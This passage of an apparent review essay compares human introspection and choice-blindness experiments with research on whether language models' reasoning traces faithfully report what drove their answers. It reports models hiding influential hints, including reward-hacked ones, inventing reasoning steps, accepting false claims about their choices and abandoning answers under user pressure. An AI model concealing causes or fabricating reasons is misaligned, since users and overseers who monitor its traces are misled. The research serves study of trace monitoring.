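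So the broad claim that people can't introspect on how they choose looks too strong. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that people often miss influences they did not attend to or would not think of as reasons, and may confidently name something more plausible instead. The results on choices between homes and films don't contradict the position effect or the finding about Maier's useless hint. In experiments that secretly swap people's choices, researchers also know that some of the reasons people give can't have produced the original choice.

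Morris and colleagues suggest testing the narrower claim directly with subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways that would be hard to guess beforehand. If people could accurately report such a change in their own choices, common knowledge about why people choose things would not explain their accuracy.

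## What models say caused their answers

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its answer much as Nisbett and Wilson tested their shoppers. They add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Leaving out the cue is an omission. A trace can also contain an invention, which is a reason that played no part in producing the answer. And a model may lack access to a cause, meaning it has no information that would let it report the cause correctly. These failures can occur together, as they did when P.S., the split-brain patient, explained why he had pointed to the shovel.

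### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the original experiment. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the traces never mentioned them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude's trace acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned this less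 than 2 per cent of the time.

Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint could be that a Stanford professor favoured option C, for example, or that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 29 per cent of the hinted runs.

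Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) also reports that the details of the cue matter. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the experiment as well as the model.

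The scoring method also matters. Young used a second system that accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other language models.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
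| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest disclosure rate when the keyword system judges the traces and the second-lowest when Claude does, which complicates Young's conclusion that models disclose rule-breaking hints more readily than social pressure. The rates probably differ because the keyword system needed only the word "professor", whereas Claude had to decide whether the trace depended on the professor's opinion. Many traces probably mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of independent work. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what we want to know. A reader could identify the professor's opinion as a possible influence from such a trace, but would be misled about how much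 it mattered.

Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint, because models sometimes change their answers after any change to the prompt. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we don't know how often this happened. A rough guide is the 186 switches produced by the sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list. If chance also produced 186 switches to the model's supposed earlier answer, and the models credited the hint in none of those traces, the disclosure rate for real influences would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5 per cent.

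A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the trace contains.

A hint experiment is good at detecting omission because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer, but it can't show whether the model could have reported the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) comes closer by planting the cause in the trace itself. One planted passage told the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The paper reports that such passages shaped the output but that models did not disclose this.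 Even with the passage in the text it was working from, the model may have been unable to tell that the passage had affected its output, just as the shoppers could not tell that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

### What a silent trace can still do

Suppose a hint that a professor favors C changes a model's answer from B to C, and the trace gives chemical reasons for C without mentioning the professor. The hint may have determined the answer before the model produced those reasons. Or it may have led the model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments then led to the answer. The trace omits a cause in both cases, but the reasons it gives affected the answer only in the second.

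Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these possibilities by mixing questions and traces. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question $x$ followed by trace $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ the trace the model writes after reading it. The direct and indirect effects of the hint are the averages of

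$$p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \quad \text{and} \quad p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the hint out but using the trace written with the hint present raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The model can't see the hint in this case, so the hint must be affecting the answer through the trace.

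Zaman and Srivastava measured these effects in three small models, using traces that their judge classed as not mentioning the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and task. When it was an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect generally dominated, which fits the idea that the model took the answer from the key and wrote the reasons afterwards. A trace that doesn't mention the hint can therefore affect the answer a good deal or hardly at all.

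The indirect effect doesn't show that the model followed the argument, because if the trace ends by saying that the answer is C, the model may simply copy the C. Also, only 36 per cent of the traces that the judge classed as mentioning the hint did so. The judge caught only 31 per cent of the traces that mentioned the hint, so some of those it classed as not mentioning it probably did. Two other tests of whether the traces mattered gave the same results when the researchers kept only traces without hint words.

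They also argue that many omissions are due to compression, because a trace can't include everything that affected the answer. When they drew 16 traces per question from Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent. This shows that the model *can* mention the professor, which counts against a complete lack of access. But a 13 per cent chance of disclosure in each trace would be enough to produce that result, so someone who reads a single trace will still usually miss the influence. For the metadata and for a hint that marked answers with black squares, drawing more traces made little difference.

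In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist makes a broader version of this argument. Many experiments count a trace as unfaithful if the answer doesn't depend on it alone, but an accurate trace can fail this test. If a question is easy, the model may work out the answer immediately, and the trace and the answer may both reflect that result. Human explanations also leave out many influences, and we don't usually conclude that they are worthless. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes a compatible point, that whether reasoning is written before or after the conclusion is fixed doesn't determine whether it is faithful.

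The blogger is especially critical of experiments that alter the trace. Suppose a machine took over your voice, made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you said "French", the experimenter would call you unfaithful for contradicting what the machine made you say. A model that ignores a false trace may likewise be correcting an error it would never have made.

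This is a strong objection to reading every such failure as deception. It is weaker against the hint experiments, where the researchers don't alter the trace and the missing cause may be what the reader needs to know. If a model takes its answer from a leaked answer key, a plausible derivation doesn't make up for leaving that out. The blogger later withdrew the post's account of Turpin's experiment as confused, but did not withdraw the post's conclusion.

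Newer evidence also weakens part of the case for reading traces. According to the post, models don't normally benefit from writing meaningless dots in place of reasoning, so the useful extra work has to appear in words. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many newer models do benefit from meaningless filler. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on an arithmetic task from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent, although GPT-5.2 hardly improved. The argument still holds for the long chains of serial steps that Korbak and colleagues describe, but in shorter computations a model may do useful work that doesn't appear in the trace.

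In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models. Their experiments suggested that traces might. A trace could be informative enough for monitoring and still omit many of the causes of a model's answer.

### Reasons for both answers

Hints are artificial, and a model might handle them differently from the biases it already has. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such biases by asking the same question in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked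 whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" 126 times. In the paper's example, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers compared 4,834 pairs of questions about places, books, films and people, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between its two questions and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

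| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

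More thinking did not always help. Allowing Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64,000 thinking tokens raised its rate to 0.25 per cent, because it often invented reasons for an answer when, with fewer tokens, it had said that it lacked the information.

The low rates are hard to interpret. A human check found that about 2 per cent of the pairs were still ambiguous, which is more than the share counted as unfaithful for many of the models. Before the researchers filtered the questions more strictly, an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reported rates of 5.3 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 7.0 per cent for ChatGPT-4o. The remaining ambiguity can't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's 13.49 per cent, but it might explain much of the unfaithfulness counted for the best models.

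It is also unclear how much of this is invention. Arcuschin and colleagues call it post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that a bias fixes the answer and the model then finds reasons for it. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls. If a model recalls the wrong release date for a film and answers accordingly, that date really did lead to the answer. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the facts changed between the two versions of the question but the type of argument did not, so faulty recall could be responsible. In another 18 per cent, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

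When a model changes its argument after a question is reversed, it isn't applying its stated rule consistently, and its trace omits whatever made it switch. But the stated argument may still have influenced the answer. Once the model had written that "south of" was meaningless, those words may have helped to produce the "no". Reversed questions are therefore better at exposing an omitted bias than at showing that the stated reasons had no effect on the answer.

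The same paper reports a clearer possible case of invention. On a hard mathematics problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for $n = 2$, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all solutions for $n \ge 2$. The trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

Researchers would need evidence about the model's internal activity to confirm that a stated reason played no part in its answer. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found internal activity associated with Texas, replaced it with activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If a trace had said that Dallas is in Texas, the result would be good evidence that the model had used that step. The same test could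 expose an invented step, but it takes a lot of work for each prompt.

### What models can report about themselves

The remaining question is whether models have any access to the causes of their answers. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of the answers they would give to other prompts. Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common property. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, they did significantly better, including on types of task they had not trained on. Each model also predicted its own answers better than other models could, an advantage over observers similar to the one Morris and colleagues found in people.

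However, a model can predict a property of its answer by silently working out the answer and then reading off the property, without knowing why it would answer that way. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini knew the reasons for their choices by giving them preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different type of choice, and randomly weighted five attributes for each one. For example, a character choosing between flats might strongly prefer low ceilings. The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights.

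The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models to state them. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the accuracy. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, as a person might. Further training on correct reports for some characters raised the correlations for other characters to about 0.75.

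This approaches the 0.80 that people achieved when choosing between homes, although the human figure is an average over individuals and the model figure pools many characters. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have taught it to *say* that it prefers them, without examining how it chooses.

The training also improved reports about choices for which the models had learned no special weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This result matters more for ordinary use, but common sense could account for some of the accuracy, since the models' own preferences presumably resemble familiar ones. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses would show how much of the accuracy depends on self-knowledge.

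Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made that kind of comparison for grammar and word prediction in 21 open models. Researchers can check a model's stated judgement about which of two sentences is more likely against the probabilities it assigns them. The stated judgements count as introspective only if they match the model's own probabilities better than they match those of a second model with nearly identical knowledge. They found that the models failed this test. Correct judgements about grammar are not evidence of self-knowledge, since a model can answer from what it knows about the language, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer from shared theories.

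The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Binder's models also did badly before training, and Plunkett's had just learned the preferences they reported. Access may depend on the subject and on what a model has been trained to report, so success in reporting preferences about flats is little evidence that models can report the influence of hints. Plunkett and colleagues also asked models directly for the weights behind their preferences, whereas the hint experiments examine what models mention unprompted in their traces. Testing the same model for the same influence in both ways would help distinguish omission from lack of access. If the model could accurately state how much a professor's opinion had affected its answer, but left the professor out of its traces, lack of access would not explain the omission.

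## Choice blindness in people and in language models

An explanation of a choice is hard to check when nobody knows the true explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, for example, showed that the position of the stockings had influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it had influenced. If researchers instead ask someone to explain a choice that person did not make, they can sometimes tell from that one answer that the reasons are false. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call this method choice blindness and present it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

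### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up. In some trials the experimenter then asked participants why they had made their choice.

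For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other woman's face. The participant received the hidden card, while the experimenter's sleeve covered the original. A participant who had pointed to one woman therefore held a picture of the other while explaining why they had chosen her.

Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. The researchers dropped two people who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants caught 46 of these (13 per cent) at the time. They did somewhat better with unlimited time, but still caught no more than 27 per cent even when the two faces also looked quite different. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no difference.

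After the session, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd. They then described the trick as an imaginary experiment to everyone who had not mentioned it. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84 per cent said they would have noticed. The researchers then explained the trick, and anyone who now said they had noticed it could pick out the photographs they thought were wrong. The researchers counted a correct pick even if the person had also picked unswapped photographs. Under this generous rule, the share of swaps caught at any stage rose to at most 26 per cent.

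### Reasons for the other face

Each participant also explained three choices that had not been swapped, so the researchers could compare the two sets of reasons. Raters who did not know which set was which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. People given the face they had not chosen were no more likely to be lost for words, and their explanations contained no more laughter. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in about 5 per cent of their explanations.

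The explanations were very short, though, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, roughly the length of "She has kind eyes and a nice smile." Raters had little to compare in such short remarks. Johansson and colleagues considered a related worry, that people were too bored for any difference to appear, and replied that the average ratings were near the middle of the scale.

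The content of participants' explanations is more revealing than their delivery. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. This is clearly confabulation, because the dark hair can't have caused that choice. Other explanations could only refer to the original face, such as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Some explanations, such as praise for a nice face, would have suited either photograph.

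The person who praised the dark hair described the photograph accurately and may well have found the hair attractive, but wrongly believed they had chosen that face. Given that belief, looking at the picture for likely reasons was a sensible way to answer the question. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do the same when they explain their real choices.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of the results, in which people confabulate most of the time and truthful explanations need special evidence. The two sets of explanations are similar, but that is not enough to support this reading, since a student who remembers an answer and a student who guesses it may write the same words. Johansson and colleagues also could not check which explanations of the real choices were true. Morris and colleagues did check people's reports against their choices between homes, and found that many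 of the reports were accurate.

### Attitudes and later preferences

Most people don't care which of two strangers looks nicer, so they should notice more often when their moral and political views are swapped, and they do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants in a survey experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) caught between 33 and 50 per cent of reversed answers at the time. They left at least half uncorrected, and some defended the opposite of the position they had just taken on a contested issue.

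Detection rates vary widely with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people caught 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent between sad ones, including those they mentioned only afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which children caught about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which adults caught nearly all changes to their answers about breaking rules, such as cheating in an exam. We therefore can't infer much from a figure of 13 per cent for unfamiliar faces about how often people would miss a swap in a choice they know well or care about.

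Swaps can also change what people choose next. Wu cites an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and a political survey by Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) in which reversing people's answers shifted their voting intentions. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that earlier studies had found a stronger preference for the swapped-in option within seconds.

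Grassi and colleagues suspect that people in such studies changed their minds and then partly forgot their first choice. They also point to two studies with conflicting results. But if the swap made people change their minds, it still affected their later preferences. The more important uncertainty is how. People might have come to like a face more just because they believed they had chosen it, or they might have persuaded themselves by listing its good points. The invented reasons would have influenced the next choice only in the second case.

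People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants rejected, with high confidence, an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. The mistaken rejection also changed their later preferences. People sometimes seem to judge what they chose partly by what they remember doing, such as which way they moved, as well as by what they wanted.

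### Noticing without saying so

A participant who notices that the photograph is wrong may prefer to say nothing. The experimenter is sitting opposite, the session is supposed to be about attractiveness, and "you have given me the wrong picture" sounds like an accusation. The participant might also suspect that they pointed at the wrong card. In either case they know what they chose, but the researchers would still count them as blind to their choice.

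Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. This is reasonable, because participants had little reason to hide that they had noticed once the researchers had explained the trick. Many were surprised, and some found it hard to believe. But the interview depends on memory, and people may forget a brief doubt about one of fifteen pairs of strangers. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents reported about 10 per cent of swaps at the time, but between 55 and 58 per cent when researchers asked them afterwards.

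Grassi and colleagues tested whether people notice a swap without relying on what they say. Pupils widen when something surprises us, so the researchers measured pupil size while participants looked at the picture they had supposedly chosen. In the main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs in thirty pairs on a screen, and the computer swapped the choice in eight of the pairs. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice.

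Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Their pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for ordinary ones, including on trials where they did not object. Afterwards, the researchers showed them all thirty pairs and asked which had been swapped. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not objected to, and rarely picked an ordinary pair by mistake. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant said "Huh? I did not choose that" when the wrong picture appeared, and then gave reasons for choosing it.

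Widened pupils are weaker evidence than this memory test, because they show only that the brain registered something unexpected. According to Grassi and colleagues, another team had found the same widening and had taken it as a sign of mental effort without awareness. The pupil data don't establish which interpretation is right, but someone who later picks out the swapped pair probably did notice the swap.

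The memory test gave a weaker result in the second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of faces that were closer to the original material. The 23 participants identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues combine both experiments to conclude that people had noticed about two-thirds of all unreported swaps, but the colour photographs raised that average considerably.

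On the other hand, a count of 20 is probably too low for the faces. People picked out only 53 per cent of the face swaps that they had *objected to aloud*, so the test misses many that they certainly noticed. They also wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the ordinary pairs. Suppose that they had silently noticed $x$ of the 68 swaps, and that these were as easy to remember as the ones they had mentioned. Then

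$$0.53x + 0.09(68 - x) = 20,$$

which gives about 32, or nearly half. If speaking up helps people to remember a swap, the true number is higher still.

We can't apply that estimate directly to the card trick, because Grassi's participants saw more swaps and objected more often as the swaps accumulated. They could also blame the computer, whereas someone who has just picked up a photograph has strong evidence that it is the one they pointed to. Still, the 13 per cent in the original experiment is best read as a minimum. Some people probably missed the swap while others noticed it and went along, in unknown proportions.

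Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) raised a different objection, that people may be able to recall a choice if someone helps them. They repeated the card experiment but, for some choices, guided participants through a careful recall of how they had chosen. Participants detected many more of the swaps in those choices. This suggests that people often still had the information when they failed to use it. It is less clear that they recovered their reasons, because remembering the face would be enough to spot the swap. The guidance may also have led people to expect that something was wrong.

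The dispute affects how we interpret the reasons people give as well as how much we think they notice. Eight of Grassi's ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew it was not their choice and were doing what the experimenter had asked. Their explanations might sound the same as those of people who believed the picture was their choice, so we can infer little from a fluent explanation about whether the speaker believes it. The same problem arises when a language model explains a choice that someone else has attributed to it.

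### Annotators who compare AI responses

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to produce the kind of response annotators prefer. Wu had fifty people recruited online do this task, each comparing twenty pairs of responses. After ten of the choices, a new page showed the response the participant had supposedly selected and asked for a written justification. In four of those ten cases, Wu had swapped in the response the participant had rejected.

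Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent. Language models then sorted the justifications by which response they drew on, and Wu checked the results:

| What the justification drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

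In one case, a participant preferred a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with the devil. The page then showed a different response, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate and cited the point about brightness, which can't have been the reason for the original choice.

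But such cases were a minority. Leaving out the objections and vague remarks, there were 111 justifications, and 62 per cent of them drew on the response the participant had originally chosen. One person wrote that the response went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of their original choice but not of the text on the page. Wu calls this implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that people wrote down the reason they remembered for their choice without reading the page again. They had just read both responses, and nothing on the page gave them cause to check. If so, they missed the swap because they assumed the page showed their choice, and the reasons they gave may have been their real ones.

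The participants probably also had weak preferences. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so many of the pairs may have been hard to choose between.

Wu argues that the result can't be due to participants doing what they thought the researcher wanted. An online study does remove the awkwardness of contradicting someone in person. But eleven participants objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. These nine may have noticed the swap and taken it for a fault in the website, or worked it out from the questions. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a developer, who receives the same data either way. That is a fair point about training data, but the difference matters if we want to know whether people have lost track of their choices.

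### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu then gave a similar task to fifteen language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses, choosing one from each pair and explaining why. In the next message, Wu praised the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. The model's original choice and explanation remained in the conversation.

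Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time. In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 objected in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it called one response unhelpful and repetitive, but praised that response as direct and focused after being told it had preferred it.

Most models appeared to do far better than people, but unlike Johansson's participants, they had their original choice written in front of them. A model only had to compare the false statement with the earlier text to correct it. Anyone else reading the conversation could have done the same, so a high detection rate is not evidence that a model remembers choosing.

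In another version, the models gave only the letter of their choice, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Wu presents this jump as the main result in the abstract, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and one became less likely to accept the statement. Six models almost never accepted it in either version.

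Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by superficially matching the statement against their earlier explanation, while others go back to the original responses. The six reliable models might simply have read the letter. DeepSeek-R1 also had the letter, even when it failed to detect the swap. Perhaps it made less use of a single letter than of a paragraph of argument. Or perhaps writing a paragraph commits it more firmly to its choice, because praising the other response would contradict everything it had just written.

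In this version, Wu removed the explanation written for the user. Wu had stripped the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and the other reasoning models from both versions, so the experiment can't show whether a model would notice the swap more often if it could reread its own trace.

A model that accepts the statement may also be obliging the user, like the participants who thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Wu tested how readily models give way by telling them correctly which response they had chosen, then saying that the other one was much better and asking them to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4 per cent. (Wu left out two models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false statement about their choice.)

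The models that gave in to the user were not choice-blind, since nobody had misled them about what they had chosen. The result shows that a model can accurately track its choice and still abandon it as soon as the user disagrees. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because which response is better is often a matter of opinion and the user may have a point. What a model said earlier is a matter of record, which may be why most models stood by their account of what they had chosen even when they gave up the preference itself.

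Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more often when their preference was weak, much as people are less likely to object when they are unsure. But Wu classified a preference as strong if it matched the human annotators' preference and weak if it did not, without measuring how strong it was. The finding may therefore mean only that models are easier to mislead about choices that most people would not have made.

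### Putting words in a model's mouth

The card trick works because the false evidence is in the participant's hand. An equivalent test for a model would have to falsify the record of the conversation, so that rereading it would support the false claim. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports running a test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026).

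Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its response. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

This alone doesn't show that the model remembered anything. Any reader could see that "bread" is an odd response to an unrelated sentence. The model might have worked out afresh what it would probably have said and noticed that the inserted word didn't fit.

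So Lindsey also added a direction for "bread" to the model's activity at the tokens of the original sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its own answer, even though the visible conversation had not changed.

Both situations can arise in a restaurant. If the waiter claims that you ordered the fish but the order slip lists soup, you can settle the matter by reading the slip, as most of Wu's models did. If someone has forged the slip to list fish, you have to remember what you wanted. Lindsey's inserted word is like the forged slip. He altered the model's activity without changing the text, so the change in the model's answer must have come from what it had stored about the earlier tokens, which later passes read through the key-value cache.

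Two comparisons make this more convincing. Adding the direction for "bread" *after* the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, did not have a similar effect. If the direction had only biased the model toward "bread", the timing should not have mattered. The model also disowned the word less often with the matching direction than with the direction for an unrelated word, so disturbing the model's activity does not by itself explain the effect.

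It is less certain that the stored activity was an intention. Lindsey altered the activity at the sentence, which may have made the sentence seem to be about bread. The model could then have judged that "bread" was a natural response without using any record of what it had planned to say. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the added activity had overwritten it, but a model could copy the sentence correctly and still associate it with bread. Lindsey acknowledges that the model might draw on anything between the raw words and a fully formed plan. Altering the activity only at the last token before the answer, where the model computes its next word, might help distinguish a changed plan from a changed reading of the sentence.

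When the model accepted the inserted word, it also made up an explanation of why that word had come to mind. In one case the explanation was plausible and the model stood by it, but with "bread" it backed away, apparently finding its own explanation strange. Johansson's participants behaved very similarly. The difference is that the model's claim to have meant the word depended on its earlier activity, even though it invented the reasons that followed. A single reply can therefore contain both a report that reflects the model's internal state and a confabulated explanation of it.

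The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, and weaker in most of the others. He stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that the results may depend on the wording, since he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment. In a separate test, he told the model that he might plant a concept in its activity and asked whether it noticed one. Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, although it never reported one when he had not planted any.

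Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, extended that test to an openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They altered the model's activity only during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped before asking whether a concept had been planted. The words of that exchange were fixed in advance, so the text did not reveal the answer. The probability that the model said yes was 0.3 per cent with a planted concept and 0.2 per cent without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent.

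Part of the planted activity's effect may come from general uncertainty that makes the model more inclined to say yes. The activity had almost no effect on questions with obvious answers, such as whether water contains hydrogen, but it raised the probability of a yes by up to 26 percentage points on questions that often mislead people, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, it affected these questions more than the question about planted concepts. General uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers could also use the model's later layers to identify which of nine concepts they had planted, with accuracy well above chance.

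The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent, the model did well even after reading meaningless filler text. The explanatory document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. A model that denies any trace of an earlier state may still hold information about it, so a single direct question is a poor test of what it can remember.

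## Which lessons transfer to reasoning traces and where the analogy breaks

Each human experiment has its own counterpart among the model experiments, and some pairs match much better than others.

| Human measure | Closest model measure | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness potential | Probe signal before the answer | Weak. Both come early, but the potential shows at most that a movement is coming, while a probe predicts which outcome will occur. Soon's left-or-right classifier is closer. |
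| W time | First sentence that states the answer | Poor. W is a remembered feeling that a person reports seconds later, whereas the sentence can affect what the model does next. |
| Interrupting sound | Forced answering | Fairly good. In both, the researcher picks the moment without knowing the outcome. |
| Swapped photograph | Edited transcript | Good if the edit replaces the record of the choice. A false claim about an intact record is a different test. |
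| Observers who guess someone's reasons | A second model that reads the same text | Good. Both show how much an outsider could work out. |
| Thinking aloud | The trace itself | Fair. Both come before the answer, but people can usually do the same task in silence. |

Both kinds of interruption also disturb what they measure. A click made people press a button regardless of what they had been about to do, and cutting a trace short made Qwen3-8B more likely to speak when it should have stayed silent. But forced answering gives more information than the click, because it shows which outcome the model favours, not only how fast it can respond.

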